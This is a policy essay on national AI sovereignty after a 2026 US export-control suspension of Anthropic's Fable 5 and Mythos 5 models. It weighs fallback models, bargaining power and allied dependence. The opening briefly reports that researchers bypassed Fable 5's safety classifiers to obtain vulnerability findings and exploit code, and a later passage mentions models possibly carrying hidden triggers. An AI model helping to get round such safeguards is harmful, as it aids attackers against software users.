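Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then got round these safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

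After the American government learned of Amazon's report, officials and Anthropic's executives argued about it in a series of calls on Friday 12 June. That afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

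The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified the suspension. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. It later tested this and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could both find the flaws without a bypass. If that is right, a Chinese supplier already offered foreigners the ability that Washington was withholding. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimising the problem.

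The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official, from Politico, who described the controls as "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials say the company brushed off their concerns even though they had told it that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

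*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, makes the best legal case for the government. Loveless argues that if officials think a model may give foreigners a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop the export at once and settle the technical argument later. That supports a quick order, but not necessarily such a broad one. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

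Other departments did not formally review the decision either. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the law required no such review. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the controls had taken the best models away from defenders.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

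Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and had promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could use Mythos 5, so some foreign security teams may have waited longer than 18 days.

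### What allied governments concluded

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, thought nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify.

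Several politicians concluded that their country or Europe needed its own models. Companies looked for a quicker solution. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. A customer that has prepared can switch suppliers within days, whereas a national model helps only if it already exists and is good enough for the job.

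### Four users without American models

A stricter test than the June episode is to suppose that every American model disappears on the same day, and to estimate how much of each user's work a given fallback would restore, first for 18 days and then for two years. Good measurements exist only for cyber security, so the entries for the other three users are judgements.

| User | Loss in 18 days | Loss in two years | Domestic model | Stored open-weight model | Another supplier |
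|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry translating files | Small delays | Improvements in quality | Restores nearly all, and more in neglected languages | Restores nearly all | Restores most, except for confidential files |
| Hospital | A drafting aid or a pilot project | Better clinical support | Restores part, after testing | Restores most, after testing | Restores most, if privacy rules allow |
| Software firm | Output and deadlines | Ground to foreign rivals | Restores little | Restores much at first, less each month | Restores most |
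| National cyber centre | Its best tool for finding flaws | Parity with attackers | Restores routine work | Restores routine work and some harder tasks | Depends on special approval |

The length of the cut-off matters because a stored model stays the same while a national programme can release new ones. Suppose the best open-weight model trails the frontier by four months, the national model trails it by two years, and the national programme then improves as fast as the frontier. A government that stored the open-weight model before the cut-off has a better model than the national one for the first 20 months, until the national programme catches up. In a two-year cut-off, the national model leads only for the last four months.

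Even this calculation is biased towards the national programme, because it assumes that the team can still buy chips and use stronger models as teachers, and that nobody abroad publishes a better open-weight model in the meantime. In an 18-day cut-off, a national model adds something only where stored foreign models are weak, as in a small language, or where the user needs to know what data the model was trained on.

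Translation is the easiest case. Ticino's tool runs on the canton's own machines, so a cut-off would not affect it. A ministry that relies on an American service could send its ordinary documents to DeepL, a German company, and have staff translate the confidential ones for 18 days. Over two years, the ministry would miss only some improvements.

A hospital's main difficulty is approval, because staff need to test each model on their own cases before using it to summarise patient records. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to consider validation procedures, limits on data handling and sector rules before switching even from Fable 5 to Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. Such checks can easily take more than 18 days, so a fallback helps in a short cut-off only if the hospital has already tested it. Otherwise doctors would write the summaries themselves, which is slower but may be safer than using an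 untested model. In a two-year cut-off, the hospital has time to test a substitute and store its weights.

The software firm has more to fear from a long cut-off, since its foreign competitors would keep their access. In June, it could have switched to Opus 4.8 the same evening, unless its systems worked only with Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses using the suspended models in production stopped in the middle of tasks. Opening an American office would not have helped, because the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

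Without any American model, the firm could have used GLM-5.2, whose August score on the Artificial Analysis index was well above those of the three entries left in South Korea's contest. A government would help a software firm more by making sure chips are available at home to run the best open-weight model than by offering it a national model.

### The cyber centre and Kimi K3

A cyber centre would probably want Kimi K3 as its fallback. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model on a simulated company network of about 20 machines (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did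 so in six and seven.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A model that succeeds once in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. But the other results also favour the closed models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of them.

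These tests measure attack skills, but defenders need much the same skills to check their own networks for weaknesses. The gap is probably smaller in practice than in the tests, because the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Since Fable 5's return, its blocked security requests have gone to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. For a foreign cyber centre without special approval, the relevant comparison is therefore between Kimi K3 and a filtered American model. Nvidia says such filters hampered Hugging Face's defenders in July.

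TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so attackers can use the model too. A centre that stores a copy therefore keeps up with attackers who rely on open-weight models, but not with a hostile state that has a better model.

How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI cyber abilities are growing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four to seven months in June, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of 2025. It warns that this result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April. In a British government test described by Woodward and Rogoyski, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated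 attack as the best model from 18 months earlier. A national model 18 months behind the frontier might therefore complete about a sixth as many steps as the best model on such a test.

An eighteen-day cutoff can do a cyber centre more lasting harm than it would do the ministry, because criminals may break in during that time through a flaw that a better model would have found. A second American supplier may not help either, because concerns about cyber misuse can restrict several suppliers at once. On the day Lutnick approved his list for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

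A trailing model is still useful. Woodward and Rogoyski call it "a floor, not parity" and list jobs it can do, such as sorting alarms, deciding which flaws to fix first and reviewing code. They also note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited old weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. For a country with limited money, fixing these is probably a better defence than training a model.

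### Military and intelligence work

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive files on classified networks with no internet connection, so a model that works with those files has to run inside the network. The supplier can install a closed model there under contract, or the state can install open weights itself. In either case, nobody can switch the model off remotely, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a closed model's supplier can stop sending updates, refuse to renew the contract or restrict what the armed forces may do with it.

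The American military has already fallen out with a supplier over such restrictions. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon wanted the right to use purchased models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a June memorandum, Trump told national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. This is roughly what Woodward and Rogoyski recommend to countries that depend on America.

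France relies more on a domestic company. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry also has Asgard, a classified AI supercomputer near Paris, which the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange built with Nvidia chips. After the June suspension, France said it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier. These choices protect France from a sudden loss of service, but it still needs American hardware for its next supercomputer.

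A trailing model is good enough for much military work. Translating intercepted messages, summarising reports, planning the delivery of spare parts and sorting drone footage for human analysts mostly require a model to meet a certain standard, not to outperform a rival's. Before AI, agencies left much of their intelligence material unexamined. Many weapons use small specialised models, because a drone cannot carry the chips for a large one, so a country's lag in general models is a poor guide to the quality of its drones.

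Other tasks depend on being better than the opponent. Detecting forged recordings requires tools that can cope with the latest forgeries. If both sides use AI to plan operations, the side with the weaker model may lose time and make worse decisions. For these purposes, a model two years behind the opponent's can be worse than having no model if commanders trust it too much.

In a conflict, a model's value depends on how it compares with the opponent's model, not with the frontier. A model far behind the frontier may still put a state ahead of a neighbour with no special access to AI, but a state facing China or Russia has to assume its opponent has a much stronger model. An open-weight fallback has a further disadvantage in war, because the enemy can download the same weights and practise against them. That is a reason to adapt the weights and keep the adapted version secret, and one of the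 better arguments for a domestic defence model, though such secrecy conflicts with the openness that makes Apertus valuable to science.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's layers

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection in place of a single national model:

- guarantees of access, negotiated with the governments that host frontier developers
- computing capacity at home to run models
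- stored open-weight models
- shared capacity with neighbouring countries
- a long-term supply of skilled people
- ordinary cyber security

By one estimate, adapting an open-weight model for a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, and independent testing and training staff cost tens of millions a year. Organisations with critical functions should have at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, and regularly practise switching to a model run domestically. None of these measures requires training a model from scratch.

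Running a large model for many people costs much more than storing its weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving Kimi K3. At AWS's Seoul price for the H200, 64 chips cost about $3.5 million a year, roughly three times as much as the 20 chips needed to hold the weights. A government would need several such installations if all its ministries switched to the model on the same day. A smaller model would cut the cost, and many users, such as the translators, would hardly notice the difference. This layer can fail if a government neglects it, but the government can fix the problem by spending more.

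Negotiated access is weaker, because it depends on the government that might break the agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some form of remedy. Even if Britain had obtained all four before 12 June, an exemption for British citizens would not have kept Fable 5 running in Britain that evening, because Anthropic could not tell British users from other foreigners. Consultation might have given the British government a few hours' notice. Any agreement the American government would sign would probably also contain an exception for emergencies, and American officials thought they were facing an emergency.

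Lutnick's list of 26 June suggests how guaranteed access could work. Anthropic was able to restore Mythos 5 to named organisations because it knew who they were. An allied government could agree a similar list in advance, covering its cyber centre, the electricity grid and the largest hospitals, and the supplier could check their staff before any crisis. This would protect only those institutions, not the country's software firms. The United States could still remove names, as Lutnick made clear in his letter, so the strength of the guarantee would depend on how much Washington would lose by breaking it.

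Woodward and Rogoyski also consider the objection that the June cutoff was an aberration. Access returned within weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have reason to resist long restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 supports this, at least for models with strong cyber abilities. It is much weaker evidence that an American government would ban an ally from using translation tools or office assistants for two years, which none has done.

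### The comparison with Galileo

Allies have built a costly alternative to an American service before, in satellite navigation. For years, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia restored its GLONASS network, while China and Europe each created a new system, called BeiDou and Galileo. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as evidence that even friendly countries will duplicate an essential service when a foreign state can withdraw it. They think the problem is worse with AI because the models belong to private companies, which have duties to shareholders and creditors.

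The comparison with Galileo, the EU's alternative to GPS, explains why governments want their own AI models, but it is a poor guide to whether they can build good ones. Galileo's builders could work towards a fixed target, because a position accurate to a metre remains just as useful if GPS improves. The EU approved development in 2002 and declared the first services open in 2016. If an AI developer took 14 years, the frontier would move many times before it finished.

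A fallback satellite system is also useful when nothing has failed, because ordinary phones combine signals from several systems and each additional one improves accuracy for everyone. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their devices kept using GPS. AI models are harder to combine. A firm that has built its software around one model has to test a replacement and often change the instructions it gives the model, and a weaker national model adds little while a stronger foreign one is available.

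Computing capacity is the part of a sovereign AI programme that most resembles Galileo. Domestic chips can run whichever model is best at the time, including one released after the foreign supplier has withdrawn. They are also useful in normal years, when they can serve hospitals and universities. But they need replacing perhaps every five years, whereas Galileo's satellites are designed to last about 12.

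## Whether a trailing model gives bargaining power

A state that can manage without foreign AI for a while should get better terms when it buys that AI. This argument for a national model can hold even if nobody ever switches to it, because the model only has to make losing foreign access less damaging.

### What a state would give up for access

The most a state will concede for frontier access is the value of that access minus the value of its fallback:

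C = F − B,

where F is what frontier access is worth to the country, B is what its best fallback is worth, and C is the ceiling on what it will give up. The concession might be money, a promise to exclude Chinese suppliers or a change in the law.

The table uses invented numbers. Frontier access is worth 100 at first, and having no AI model is worth 10, because people can still work with ordinary software.

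| Case | Frontier access | Best fallback | Most the state will concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| National model | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Frontier pulls ahead, national model improves a little | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Frontier pulls ahead, no fallback | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| National model, after a rival gets frontier access | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A national model worth 60 cuts the ceiling from 90 to 40. If the frontier then doubles in value and the model rises only to 80, the ceiling climbs to 120, higher than before the country had any model. Without the model it would be 190, so the model now lowers the ceiling by 70 instead of 50. A national programme can therefore become more useful in negotiations every year while the country's position gets worse.

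The last row covers relative tasks, in which a model's value depends on what rivals have. If the country relies on its model to defend its networks and hostile hackers then obtain a frontier model, the value of the fallback might drop from 60 to 20. That would double the ceiling even though the national model hasn't changed. A supplier could cause the same drop by serving the country's competitors first.

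What the state actually pays is usually below the ceiling, because the supplier also loses something if the talks fail. In the standard solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for such problems, two equally strong bargainers split the gain from a deal evenly. The price is then

p = (F − B − L) / 2,

where L is the loss to the supplier's side from having no deal, such as lost sales or a shortage of some part that the customer makes. With L at zero, the country pays 45 without a fallback and 20 with the national model. If refusal would cost the supplier's side 30, the country pays 30 without a fallback and 5 with one. A state can thus lower the price by needing access less, as a national model allows, or by making refusal more expensive.

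B is the value of the best available fallback, whoever made it. If a free Chinese open-weight model is worth 55 to the country, a national model worth 60 lowers the ceiling by only 5, and one worth 40 doesn't lower it at all. In August, the three entries left in South Korea's contest all scored below the leading Chinese open-weight models. For general work, they would add nothing to South Korea's bargaining position, though they may add something for work in Korean or for files that officials won't trust to Chinese models. They would add much more if foreign developers stopped publishing weights.

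The formula leaves out the cost of building the fallback, which could exceed what it saves. It also assumes that the threat to walk away is believable, though a government's own banks and software firms would lobby hard against having to use a worse model. As long as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, prices stay moderate whatever the fallback is worth, unless Washington restricts all three at once.

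Most importantly, the formula depends on the other side wanting something. According to Leicht, the American government used export controls against Fable 5 in June for domestic security reasons, without seriously considering the effect on allies. A fallback would have kept some work going during those 18 days, but it couldn't have secured an exemption from officials who weren't negotiating.

### Evidence that governments trade access

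Japan is the best-documented case. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 50 companies and organisations, and a number of American banks had it by the spring. On 12 May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met officials of Japan's three largest banks in Tokyo. The American side signalled that it would consider giving them access, which the Japanese government had also requested from Washington (Jiji's *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*). Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that Bessent had promised the government and financial institutions access within two weeks (The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*). On 2 June, she confirmed that both were among about 150 new recipients in more than 15 countries (Adnkronos' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, 2026).

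Features and Targets takes Bessent's message as evidence that Washington uses access as a tool of foreign policy. It is odd for a cabinet member to announce who will get a private company's product. But none of these reports mentions a Japanese concession, and a favour granted in more than 15 countries at once gives little leverage over any one of them. Washington also had its own reason to help, since the two governments had promised to respond together to cyberattacks on the financial system. The reports also don't suggest that Japan's own models affected the outcome.

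The two governments do discuss AI alongside other business. When Bessent and Katayama spoke again in December, the American summary covered critical minerals, the yen and "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Reaffirms U.S.-Japan Alliance in Call With Finance Minister Katayama* (2026). The summary doesn't mention any link between these subjects, although discussing them together makes it easy to link them.

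In September, the White House asked American developers to let the US government review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the stated reason as "Because they're American companies". Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. By 11 October, the administration had reversed its position and restored British access after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC and The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), both rely on a report in the Telegraph, so they count as one piece of evidence.

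Britain got its access back within weeks without a national model. The institute's work is useful to the Americans, whose evaluators had tested Kimi K3 with the institute in July, and that probably helped. But Narayan argues that Britain must develop more technology at home to have a greater say over AI.

Washington appears to be moving towards tiered access. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access to Anthropic's models whenever it sees fit. Before NATO's July summit in Ankara, Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) said that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Features and Targets compares this with the F-35 fighter programme, where a partner's access depends on its alignment with Washington and its investment.

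The United States has stated its condition for partnership most clearly in the case of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on supply chains for AI. KSAT's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) quotes the State Department's position that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while they engage substantively with rival initiatives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that a leaked draft letter had made the same demand of 35 partner countries in August. The demand's immediate target is a Chinese-led organisation that Kazakhstan joined three weeks after joining Pax Silica. Kazakhstan could attract both sides because it has critical minerals and cheap electricity. It has signed an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion.

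Brookings points out that the draft letter never names China. The letter's objection is to membership of any "duplicative" initiative whose expectations conflict with Washington's, which could include a joint model built by Europe, Japan and South Korea. A state might therefore have to give up its fallback to get access. In the invented numbers, a state that gives up a model worth 60 to secure this year's deal would raise its ceiling in the next negotiation from 40 to 90.

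The Gulf deals also had explicit terms, with Abu Dhabi limiting its ties with China and promising large investments in return for chips. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, concludes that the UAE gained leverage by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American firms, but that it exchanged reliance on Beijing for deeper reliance on Washington and had to adopt American security standards. Joshi describes the UAE's open-weight models as part of its sovereignty strategy but attributes its leverage to the hosting and investment.

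Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state builds strength in some areas and spreads its dependence among partners. Her main example is a February 2026 agreement for the Emirati company G42, MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India. Emirati capital will fund it, and Indian rules will govern the data. This gives India a source of computing power besides the large American cloud companies and gives the UAE a position in a huge market. But the chips are still American, so the deal does little to protect India from changes in US export policy.

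### Chokepoints and retaliation

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Nvidia's processors depend on these machines. On paper, the Dutch government could therefore impose a far larger loss on the United States than any country could with a national model. Chatham House calls ASML a geopolitical bargaining chip, and many Europeans hope to trade positions like ASML's for secure access to AI.

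The trouble is what happens next. Suppose that using the chokepoint costs the supplier's side 30, but leads it to retaliate in a way that costs the user R. Failure of the talks is now worse for both, and the price becomes

p = (F − B − L + R) / 2.

With no fallback and a retaliation cost of 50, the country pays 55, more than the 45 it would have paid without the threat. A chokepoint helps only if the country using it would suffer less from the ensuing fight than the other side. Features and Targets applies the same test. A middle power must be able to endure escalation both in the chip trade and in other areas, such as tariffs and defence, and few can.

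Dylan tested the idea in an earlier post, *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which draws on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials. Brookings lists what Washington could do to a group of middle powers that tried to build independent capacity: put conditions on licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage countries, or impose measures under its national-security trade law. American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so the United States controls part of the Dutch chokepoint.

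China withstood American pressure in 2025. On 29 September the Trump administration extended its export rules to foreign affiliates of companies on its restricted list, and ten days later Beijing responded with licence requirements for rare-earth metals and magnets. According to War on the Rocks, the two sides then agreed to suspend their measures for a year. China is a rival of the United States, whereas the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on it for defence. The Netherlands and Japan have already given way to American pressure to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

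*The Limits of Leverage*, by the blogger guywj, warns that founders may also avoid starting companies in a country whose government uses successful firms as leverage against other countries. Middle powers also have only one or two positions of leverage each, so they have little room for error.

Leicht makes a more modest proposal, in which a coalition of middle powers would threaten to withhold machines and materials only if Washington stopped selling it chips. The demand is small, and Nvidia would have a strong interest in persuading the American government to accept it, because it needs both the machines and the customers. Brookings opposes even describing these supplies as instruments of pressure, since that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Leicht's plan is more believable than a demand for access to frontier models, but it commits the coalition's strongest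 leverage to keeping its chip supply.

### Sites, customers and skills

Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage, because an electricity shortage could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030. But the Gulf states, Canada, Sweden and Finland can all offer cheap energy or a cool climate. A developer that dislikes one country's terms can go to another, so a host country gains much leverage only if it can supply electricity years before its competitors.

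Within a single deal, the host has more bargaining power before construction, when it can ask for guaranteed access to models or a share of the computing capacity. Afterwards it has buildings and power lines on its territory, but the American company controls the models and Washington controls the supply of replacement chips. Chatham House therefore advises governments to use their assets when they align with a superpower, and to have the agreement state when the other side may suspend access.

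A large market gives leverage over companies. European rules have changed how large American technology firms behave, as Brookings acknowledges. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, advises governments to combine their national demand so that suppliers compete for it. This can win better prices, data protection or a guaranteed share of scarce computing power. Such leverage is much less useful against a government order, like the one in June that made Anthropic stop serving foreign customers when it wanted to continue.

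Regulation is also weaker if the state has no alternative supplier. A developer that finds the rules too costly can withhold its best model from that market, and the regulator must then either relax the rules or leave its firms with weaker models. A good fallback would help here, which is why Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

Skilled people can give a state influence, as those at Britain's testing institute probably did, but they can also leave or sell their company. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss for Britain and recommends giving governments the power to block such sales.

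Industrial data is harder to move. Noetra, a Japanese project with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. The participating firms can train a shared model while keeping their raw data in their own plants, so competitors can cooperate and foreign developers can't collect the data from the web. Brookings sees this as a source of leverage, although Noetra's planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips leaves it exposed to American export policy. A model that runs factory machines well could give Japan more bargaining power than a general chatbot two years behind the frontier, because American developers might want to buy access to it.

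### The dispute over a fallback laboratory

Features and Targets argues that a state-backed laboratory would give a country a better fallback and weaken American developers' power over prices, but that access to American frontier models should remain the priority. If the laboratory's models became popular abroad, American companies might publish better ones in response.

The post's case for a fallback is weak in the competitive areas it focuses on, such as national security, where small differences in capability matter. These are the relative tasks, on which a trailing model loses most of its value when an opponent has the frontier model. The case is stronger for work that requires trust in the model more than the highest ability. An intelligence agency might reasonably prefer a weaker domestic model to a Chinese one that could contain a hidden trigger, and for that agency the Chinese model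 doesn't count as a fallback.

Tony Blair's foreword to the institute's paper calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. Song and colleagues argue that a country gains influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, such as data, energy or specialised models. They also say that avoiding the best foreign systems itself threatens sovereignty, because a state with poor tools is less able to defend itself and serve its citizens. In the formula's terms, they want to raise L, the supplier's loss from refusing, whereas Features and Targets argues for raising B.

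The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues also want credible fallbacks for health care and national security, and they recommend small models adapted to local needs. The remaining disagreement is whether a government should pay to train its own large general model. B depends on the best fallback from any source, so the answer depends mainly on whether developers will keep releasing good open-weight models that the country can trust.

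Chatham House describes four routes for middle powers: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other states, or hedge by using several suppliers. Specialising means guessing years in advance which component will be scarce. Hedging needs staff who can make different systems work together, and Washington's demand for exclusive loyalty would make it more expensive. Alignment is the quickest route to good models, but Chatham House calls it a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide them.

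Chatham House published its paper in February and last revised it in March, before that bet went wrong. The June order cut off Emirati and Japanese customers along with everyone else. Alignment may still have helped those countries get chips or earlier access to Mythos, but it did not protect them the one time Washington cut off a model.

Leicht argues against the fallback laboratory. If Washington restricts access to frontier models and frontier AI is decisive, he says, a model some months or years behind doesn't solve the problem. If access stays open, a country is better off buying the best models and spending its money on putting them to use. This is the reasoning behind his charge of "sovereignty theatre".

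Leicht's argument is strong at both extremes, but most restrictions so far lie between them. Washington has delayed access, rationed it and reserved it for chosen organisations, without ending ordinary commercial sales for long. Under such partial limits, a ministry that can use domestic models for translation and drafting has less reason to accept a bad deal, even though its cyber centre still needs frontier models. Leicht concedes that models close behind the frontier slightly reduce American developers' leverage and give a country secure tools for work that doesn't need the frontier. He supports encouraging the developers of such models through ordinary economic policy, provided that nobody mistakes the result for sovereignty.

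### If AI speeds up AI research

All these arguments assume that a lag of a given length will continue to matter about as much as it does now. Leicht doubts this. AI agents already write and run much of the code at leading laboratories, and if the best agents remain inside the companies that made them, those companies will improve faster than their followers. Followers would also find it harder to learn from the best models, because they can't train on the answers of a model that its developer keeps for itself and a few approved customers.

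The imaginary national model trailed the frontier by 20 points, or 16 months, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026. Suppose both had been improving by 15 points a year, and AI agents then double the frontier developers' speed to 30 points a year while the national programme continues at 15.

| Months after the speed-up | Frontier | National model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
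|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | 147 | 20 | 16 |
| 8 | 187 | 157 | 30 | 16 |
| 16 | 207 | 167 | 40 | 16 |
| 28 | 237 | 182 | 55 | 22 |

For 16 months after the frontier speeds up, the lag doesn't change, because the national model is still reaching levels of ability that the frontier reached at its old speed. The gap in ability doubles over those months. The lag then starts to grow by six months every year. A minister who tracked only the lag in months would notice the change more than a year late.

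The result reverses if the national team has the same agents and also doubles its speed. After eight months it would still be 20 points behind, but its lag would have halved to eight months. Being able to buy the best research agents would therefore matter more than most other kinds of access, but developers have a clear reason to refuse to sell them. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and expects that competitors might do the same.

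The effect could be smaller for two reasons. Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, so no company has kept its secrets for long so far, although Leicht thinks that laboratories are stopping this by dividing up their staff's knowledge. New ideas also need testing on chips, so agents that write code twice as fast may not double the pace of progress. Leicht describes a mechanism but does not measure how much faster it would make the leaders.

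Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare successive AI systems to generations of fighter aircraft. A small fleet of fifth-generation jets would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. If AI models work the same way, a country can't compensate for a growing gap by running more copies of an older model. The comparison fits cyber defence or military planning much better than translation. Clancy and Naugle also describe their proposed measures of national AI power as only notional.

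When a government should negotiate depends partly on whether it expects the gap to widen. If AI-accelerated research widens it, F grows faster than B and the state's ceiling rises every year, so the state should seek long agreements now. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from a June workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, instead describes the American lead as a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how AI spreads. On that view, middle powers will have better alternatives later and can wait. A long agreement also protects a country only while Washington keeps to it, and in June the Commerce Department changed the terms in a single afternoon.

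## Effects on the rivalry between the United States and China

A government that pays for its own model must still choose whose chips to run it on and, usually, whose weights to start from. American and Chinese suppliers both want that business. According to CNAS, the 67 countries in the sovereign AI index produce 90 percent of economic output outside the United States and China.

### The American AI Exports Program

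In July 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies form consortia to supply all five layers of an AI system: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications for particular sectors. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States.

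Companies had submitted 78 applications by the June deadline. On 16 November, the department chose 33 consortia and renamed the programme the American SI (for "Super Intelligence") Exports Program. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, in the Free Press Journal, counts 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". From 30 November, companies could also apply for support on a single deal and supply only the layers the buyer needs.

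Most of the benefits go to the sellers, who get introductions to foreign governments, faster handling of export licences and referrals for federal finance. The department does not guarantee the licence or the money, and the listed benefits do not include a promise to the buyer that supply will continue. A ministry that had bought a package built on Fable 5 would have lost the model in June, along with all its other users.

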